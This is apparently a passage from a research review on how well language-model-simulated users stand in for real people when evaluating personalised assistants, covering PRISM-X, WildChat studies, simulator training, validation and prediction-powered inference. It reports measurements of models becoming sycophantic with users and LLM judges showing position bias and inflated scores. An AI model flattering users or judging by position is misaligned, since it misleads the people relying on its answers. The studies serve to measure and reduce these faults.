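### PRISM-X repeated with GPT-4o

Kirk and colleagues repeated the PRISM-X experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The prompt contained the participant's demographics, system string and description of their values. In one version, GPT-4o read the four conversations the participant had held and ranked the models. In the other, it received only the instructions for the type of conversation, talked with all four models itself and then ranked them. The comparison covers 1,855 trials from 497 participants.

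The simulation worked well for the population as a whole. The researchers estimated each model's overall strength from all the rankings, separately for people and for GPT-4o. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.99 when GPT-4o read the human conversations and 0.98 when it held its own conversations. However, a high correlation is easy to get with only four models when two of them are clearly ahead. When GPT-4o read the human conversations, it also placed pooled tuning above personalised tuning, whereas people narrowly favoured personalised tuning.

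The results for individuals were much worse. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that are in the same order in two rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Compared with the participant's ranking | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order | Same favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 79% | 68.8% |
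| GPT-4o, reading the participant's conversations | 0.22 | 61% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4o, holding its own conversations | 0.11 | 56% | 32.3% |
| The overall human order, used for everyone | about 0.22 | about 61% | about 33% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 25% |

The row for the overall human order is estimated from the published odds of each model being ranked first. This order uses no information about the individual, yet it ranks pairs about as accurately as GPT-4o did after reading the person's conversations, and more accurately than GPT-4o did after holding its own conversations. GPT-4o identified the favourite more often when it could read the real conversations, but it may simply have recognised the better conversation. Running the same judge without the profile would show how much the profile contributed.

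Simulated rankings can be right overall but wrong for individuals because many of their errors cancel out when averaged. Position bias is one such error. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the model listed first as best in 44.9% of trials and the model listed last as best in 7.2%. People ranked the model in any given position as best 23% to 29% of the time. Because the order was random, GPT-4o's bias helped every model equally. With a fixed order, the model listed first would probably have won.

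GPT-4o also rewarded length, specificity and sycophancy about as strongly as people did. This may help explain why it reproduced the overall ranking, but it also means simulated approval does not protect against a flattering model.

### Different topics and different conversations

Simulated users, played by GPT-4o, chose safer topics than real participants, often raising general policy debates such as universal basic income, remote work and work-life balance. Only real participants brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, UK immigration or events after GPT-4o's training data ended. Conversations also varied far less between simulated users than between real ones. The gap was largest for emotional wellbeing, where real users' conversations varied most.

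GPT-5.4 scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits:

| Trait of the user's messages | Real participants | GPT-4o as participant |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness, such as informal or clipped phrasing | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Sycophancy towards the model | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Volunteering personal values and experiences | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating facts from the profile word for word | 1.4 | 3.6 |

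These differences changed how the tested models behaved. The same models gave responses that were 0.4 points more sycophantic and 1.3 points more opinionated with simulated users than with people.

The researchers then examined how each side influenced the other in conversations with at least three user messages. When a real user was one point more sycophantic in one turn, the model was on average 0.15 points more sycophantic in the next, after accounting for its own previous score. When a simulated user was one point more sycophantic, the model became 0.08 points less sycophantic. The model's influence on the user was 0.06 points for both real and simulated users. Sycophancy therefore tended to build up in real conversations because each side increased the other's, whereas simulated users did not increase the model's. A test that used these simulated users could miss this buildup.

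Kirk and colleagues present the replication as a test of a common but simple method, not of the best possible simulator. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time of the experiment.

### Three places where models and human raters disagree

Newer models have some of the same problems. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues split personalisation into three steps: extracting facts about a user from past conversations, selecting the facts that matter for a new request, and writing a response that uses them. They used real conversations from WildChat and asked human raters to judge each step.

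For extraction, Llama 3.3 70B listed facts about real users and about the simulated users in three synthetic datasets. Raters rejected or doubted the facts about real users 22 percentage points more often. More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from a single translation request that someone was learning French. In others, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as the work experience in a fictional cover letter. A small classifier trained on the raters' verdicts could flag many of these errors. In a trial with 250 extracted facts, sending the flagged ones back for revision raised the acceptance rate from 58% to over 90%.

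For selection, three raters and five language models decided whether each fact should affect the response to a given request. The raters considered about 20% of the facts relevant, while the models chose 40% to 60%. In one example, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The models agreed with one another more than the raters did (average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 versus 0.43), but agreement between models and raters was only 0.30. Agreement among several LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may all make the same mistake.

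In the final step, the models wrote responses using only the facts that most raters had considered relevant. Even so, raters found more than half of the personalised responses no better than generic ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference, the best models averaged slightly above 3 and two open models averaged below 3. Every LLM judge gave higher scores than the raters did.

Some judges seem to have rewarded visible personalisation. Several open models gave higher scores to responses that explicitly mentioned a fact about the user, such as an interest in machine learning, whereas the raters hardly cared. Models that often mentioned such facts in their own responses also tended to reward this as judges, although that pattern is based on five models.

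The best LLM judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, but the raters' scores had an average correlation of only 0.33 with one another. The low correlation is therefore weaker evidence against the judges than their inflated scores.

All of these raters judged responses written for strangers. The real users might have valued a response that the raters thought no better, or found a mention of their private life more intrusive than an outsider would. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the person a response is written for should ideally judge it.

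### Predicting a particular person's choices

A simulator might do better if it learns from a person's past judgements instead of a profile. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32 trained annotators, who chose between two responses or said they were neutral. Some judged helpfulness, some judged harmlessness, and ten judged both. Each annotator made 100 judgements per task, with 40 available as examples for the simulator's prompt and 60 kept for testing.

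A language model given no examples correctly predicted 45% of harmlessness judgements and 50% of helpfulness judgements. The best overall set-up, which used eight of the annotator's past judgements and transcripts of the annotator explaining them, reached 58% for harmlessness and 56% for helpfulness. Adding records of clicks and reading time often made predictions worse. Averaged over all set-ups, the simulator's gain was only 2.8 percentage points for harmlessness and 1.4 for helpfulness.

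As a control, the researchers also gave the simulator examples from the wrong annotator. It was 3 to 4 points more accurate with examples from the right one, so it did learn something about individuals. But it didn't significantly beat the much simpler rule of always predicting the annotator's most common label. The difference was −1.9 points for harmlessness and +4.2 for helpfulness.

Personalisation matters most for people who disagree with the majority, and they were harder to simulate. When an annotator's label differed from the consensus, the simulator predicted that label correctly about 36% of the time. He and colleagues point out that predicting the consensus would score zero on these cases, but a random guess among three labels would score 33%. They did not ask annotators to repeat any judgements later, so the highest achievable accuracy is unknown.

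Giving a simulator more information about a person doesn't necessarily make it accurate. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports 19 preregistered studies of simulators that were given each person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms, the simulated answers correlated with the human answers at 0.20 on average. The simulators were only slightly more accurate than the same language model without the personal information.

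### How simulated users react to disagreement

A simulator that matches average behaviour can still react wrongly to what a model says. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) tested this on WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed an opinion the user stated. Huang compared the user's actual next message with the one a simulator wrote at the same point.

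Real users who replied pushed back after 20.5% of challenges and 8.2% of endorsements. The main simulator, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, pushed back after 27.1% of both. The simulator was much more sensitive than real users to whether the assistant was correct. After an endorsement, it pushed back 16% of the time if a judge model considered the endorsed opinion correct and 58% if not, compared with 7% and 12% for real users. In one conversation about black holes, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument. The real user repeated the argument, while the simulator corrected it, despite being supposed to play the person who believed it.

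A sycophancy test needs users who push back even when the assistant is right. This simulator's users push back mostly when the assistant is wrong, so the test measures fact-checking more than resistance to social pressure.

Other recent models came closer. The difference in pushback rate between challenges and endorsements was 8 percentage points for gpt-6.1-sol, and 17 and 20 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 on a smaller set of conversations. But the two Claude models pushed back after 43% to 50% of challenges, more than twice as often as people. Showing gpt-6-luna real reactions to similar messages brought its overall pushback rate closer to the human rate without making it more sensitive to disagreement. Telling it to use only what the user seemed to know restored much of the difference between challenges and endorsements, but it still disputed challenges it considered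 wrong.

Language models assigned all the labels in this study, including whether a message counted as pushback. One alternative judge found almost no gap between gpt-6-luna and real users on 100 conversations, so the size of the effect is less certain than its interval suggests.

### Errors that depend on the task and the speaker

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and real customers of a GPT-4o shopping assistant. They measured whether the assistant completed a task, such as changing an order, rather than whether the customer liked it. Switching the model that played the customer changed the assistant's success rate from 67% to 76%.

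For the human comparison, the researchers chose 18 tasks, ranging from those the assistant had failed in all five simulated runs to those it had completed in all five. This selection set the simulated success rate at 50%, and the rate with American participants was 45%. The overall rates were similar, but the rates at each level of difficulty differed by 15 points on average. On tasks where the assistant had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 31% of real ones. Part of this gap may be chance, because the researchers used the same five runs to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulated rates.

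The simulator also represented some groups less accurately. Its average error was 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The assistant succeeded with 51% of the first group and 39% of the second. A developer who tested only on simulated customers would have missed that difference in success rates.

### Simulators built from real conversations

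Assistants prompted to act as users do it poorly, partly because developers trained them to be helpful, articulate and patient. Several groups have therefore built simulators from records of real users. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes RealUserSim, which extracts a profile from a real person's conversations and puts it in the simulator's prompt. The profile includes demographic details, instructions about how the person behaves and examples of their messages.

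Others train the simulator itself. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains language models to write the user's side of a conversation, and these models matched human behaviour better than assistants prompted to play a user. *HumanLM* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to infer a person's state of mind before replying as that person. An LLM judge scores the inferred state and the reply against the person's real response, and the score is used as the reward.

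Training simulators on human data makes them more realistic. *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a 9-billion-parameter simulator scored 94.0 on RealUserSim's measure of behavioural fidelity, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), assistants trained with a simulator fine-tuned on human data outperformed those trained with role-playing models, mainly on open-ended tasks.

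A simulator can be realistic in one way and not in another. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) found that real WildChat users wrote 4.3 messages per conversation, at 113 words each. Prompted simulators usually wrote 6.5 to 8.6 shorter messages. A length instruction reduced this to 4.5 messages, but they were still too short, at 92 words each. *UXBench Pro* gave simulators examples of real messages. This made the wording more realistic for 11 of 12 models but did not consistently improve how they gave feedback. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares real and simulated conversations separately on eight dimensions, including length, emotion, feedback and errors.

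None of this establishes that the simulated user prefers the response the real person would prefer. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), for example, instructs its LLM judge to score how users behave and ignore what they talk about. A simulator could copy a person's spelling and impatience perfectly and still prefer a response that the person would not.

Newer general-purpose models do not reliably close the gap either. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) ranked the older Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o as the most realistic simulators. Huang's results varied widely among models released around the same time. Grounded simulators may well predict individual preferences better than GPT-4o did in PRISM-X, but the evidence for them so far concerns behaviour in conversation. A direct test would have them predict the PRISM-X participants'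 rankings, using the data Kirk and colleagues released.

### Validating a simulator before using it

The human data needed to validate a simulator depend on the claim the simulator will support. For each claim, the table lists what the simulator has to reproduce and a simple rule it should beat.

| Claim | What the simulator must reproduce | Rule to beat |
|---|---|---|
| One system is better overall | The order of several systems that people have ranked | The system with longer responses wins |
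| The improvement has a certain size | The gaps between those systems | There is no difference |
| One group gains less than another | The gap within each group | Every group has the same gap |
| A given person prefers one response | That person's choices on new questions | The person's most common answer, or the overall favourite |
| A model's behaviour changes how users react | The change in human reactions | Users always react at the average rate |

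A simulator that passes one of these tests may fail another. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used simulators to predict how often people rely on an AI answer in five subjects. In their main comparison, the most accurate simulator misjudged the differences between subjects by 8.3 percentage points on average. Assuming no differences would have given an error of 4.6 points. The models were fairly old and the human data came from one small study, but the result shows why simulators should be compared with a simple rule.

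As in the final test, participants should come from the population and groups that the claim covers, and some of them should answer the same questions twice. Suppose their repeated choices agree 75% of the time, predicting the overall favourite matches 60% of their choices, and the simulator matches 63%. The simulator has then closed only a fifth of the gap between a prediction that uses no information about the person and the person's own consistency. As with personalised models, self-consistency is a benchmark rather than a strict upper limit.

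Each simulated comparison should run in both orders. If the choice changes with the order, the evaluator can count it as no preference. Several simulators are better than one, since a result that depends on a single simulator is unreliable. Kirk and colleagues also recommend starting simulated conversations from current news and adjusting the simulators' style to match human messages.

A validated simulator is most useful for screening. A team with 12 versions of a personalised model can test all of them on simulated users and drop those that do worse by more than the simulator has misjudged similar gaps in the past. The team can then test the remaining versions with real users, alongside the generic and pooled models. In PRISM-X, this approach would have correctly eliminated personalised prompting, but it could not have settled whether personalised tuning was better than pooled tuning.

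### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

Simulated answers can also make a human study more precise, even if they are biased. The method is called prediction-powered inference. The evaluator simulates answers for a large number of person-question pairs and collects human answers for a smaller random sample. The corrected estimate is

human average + λ × (simulated average over the large set − simulated average over the human sample)

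Suppose real people answer 400 questions and rate the personalised system 1.0 point above the pooled one. Simulated users give it a lead of 5.0 points on the same 400 questions and 6.0 points on 20,000 others. The simulators exaggerate the lead, but their answers also suggest that the 400 questions were slightly unfavourable to the personalised system. With λ = 0.4, the corrected estimate is 1.0 + 0.4 × (6.0 − 5.0), or 1.4 points. Adding ten points to every simulated answer would not change the estimate, because the bias cancels out in the subtraction.

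The benefit depends on c, the correlation between simulated and human answers to the same questions. The best λ is c multiplied by the standard deviation of the human answers and divided by that of the simulated ones. With n human answers, N other simulated answers and σ² for the variance of human answers, the variance of the estimate is then

σ² × [(1 − c²)/n + c²/N]

With unlimited simulated answers, the second term disappears and the variance falls to σ²(1 − c²)/n. Simulation can therefore reduce the human sample by at most a fraction c². The table applies this reduction to the 2,600 independent choices needed to confirm a lead as small as the one in PRISM-X.

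| Correlation c | Human sample saved | Human choices still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 2,496 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1,950 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1,326 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 494 |

The average correlation in the digital-twin studies was 0.20, which would save almost nothing. For choices that split evenly between two systems, c = 0.2 means that the simulator matches 60% of human choices, and c = 0.7 means that it matches 85%. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o ordered 61% of pairs correctly after reading the human conversations, which would save about 5%. The saving could be smaller still, because part of that agreement arises from GPT-4o and the users both rating the tuned models higher, which doesn't help predict which users will prefer one particular system to another.

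People's inconsistency also limits how much simulated users can reduce the sample of real users needed. If a person's ratings of the same response on two occasions have a correlation of 0.5, even a simulator that perfectly predicts their stable tastes cannot cut the sample by more than half, because the random part of each rating is unpredictable.

*Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) reports that when predictions explain 60% of the variance, 1,000 human answers combined with 10,000 simulated ones are worth about 2,174 human answers alone. With 100,000 simulated answers, they are worth 2,463. The formula above gives the same figures, and the value cannot exceed 2,500 however many simulated answers are added.

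*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) confirms the c² rule in simulations but finds it unreliable with fewer than 20 human answers. The rule also assumes that all answers are independent. Answers in a personalisation study are not independent, so the large set needs profiles of additional people, not just more simulated answers from the same participants.

Without human answers to the question being studied, an evaluator cannot remove the bias in simulated answers, and a huge simulated sample gives a precise but biased estimate. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes a partial safeguard. It uses earlier questions answered by both people and simulated users to find how many simulated answers an evaluator can use before the confidence interval becomes too narrow to trust. If that number is 80, the evaluator should report an interval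 based on 80 simulated answers, even if 10,000 are available. This only works if the new question resembles the earlier ones.

### Asking the people whom simulators misjudge

Human labels can also improve the data for training a personalised model. If simulators predict some people well and others badly, a developer with a limited budget has to decide whom to ask for labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA) for this decision. WAPA starts with simulated labels for every person and prompt, then chooses which ones to replace with real labels.

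A simulated label is a probability p̂ that the person prefers the first of two responses. Three other language models make their own predictions, and their average, μ, serves as an estimate of the true probability. The expected squared error of the simulated label is then

s = μ(1 − p̂)² + (1 − μ)p̂²

If p̂ is 0.9 and the other models also average 0.9, s is 0.09 and there is little reason to ask the person. If they average only 0.3, s rises to 0.57, and a real label would be much more valuable.

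WAPA treats the accuracy of a person's labels as that person's utility, U, which equals one minus the average error. It combines these utilities with a formula related to the generalised means used for population scores. The value of asking person i about a prompt is approximately proportional to

s × w_i × (U_i + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

The developer can give priority to a chosen group through the weight w_i, and to people whose labels are inaccurate by lowering ρ. In the experiments with ρ = −5, a question to someone with a utility of 0.77 counts 58% more than an equally informative question to someone with a utility of 0.87. WAPA picks the most valuable question, updates the utility of the person asked and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this step-by-step choice is optimal if the estimated errors are correct.

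With a budget that covered 20% of the labels, WAPA raised average utility from 82% to 90% in one of four main datasets, while choosing questions at random raised it to 86%. Among the tenth of users with the least accurate labels, WAPA raised average utility from 77% to 88%, while random choice raised it to 82%. Models trained on the resulting data achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that came from replacing all the labels.

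However, the "human" labels in the training experiments were synthetic, and the people were personas. Thirteen human raters ranked some of the trained models' responses and preferred WAPA's to those from random selection, but they judged how well each response suited a persona rather than themselves. WAPA also relies on other language models to reveal a simulator's mistakes. If all the models wrongly predict someone's preferences in the same way, their predictions agree and WAPA is unlikely to ask that person. Zhang and colleagues found that models agree more with one another than with people, which suggests that this could happen often.

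A developer can reduce this risk by using part of the budget to ask real users randomly chosen questions. Their answers can reveal errors that the models share, and they also provide the random human sample that prediction-powered inference requires. WAPA's own selection does not provide such a sample because it favours questions the simulator probably gets wrong.
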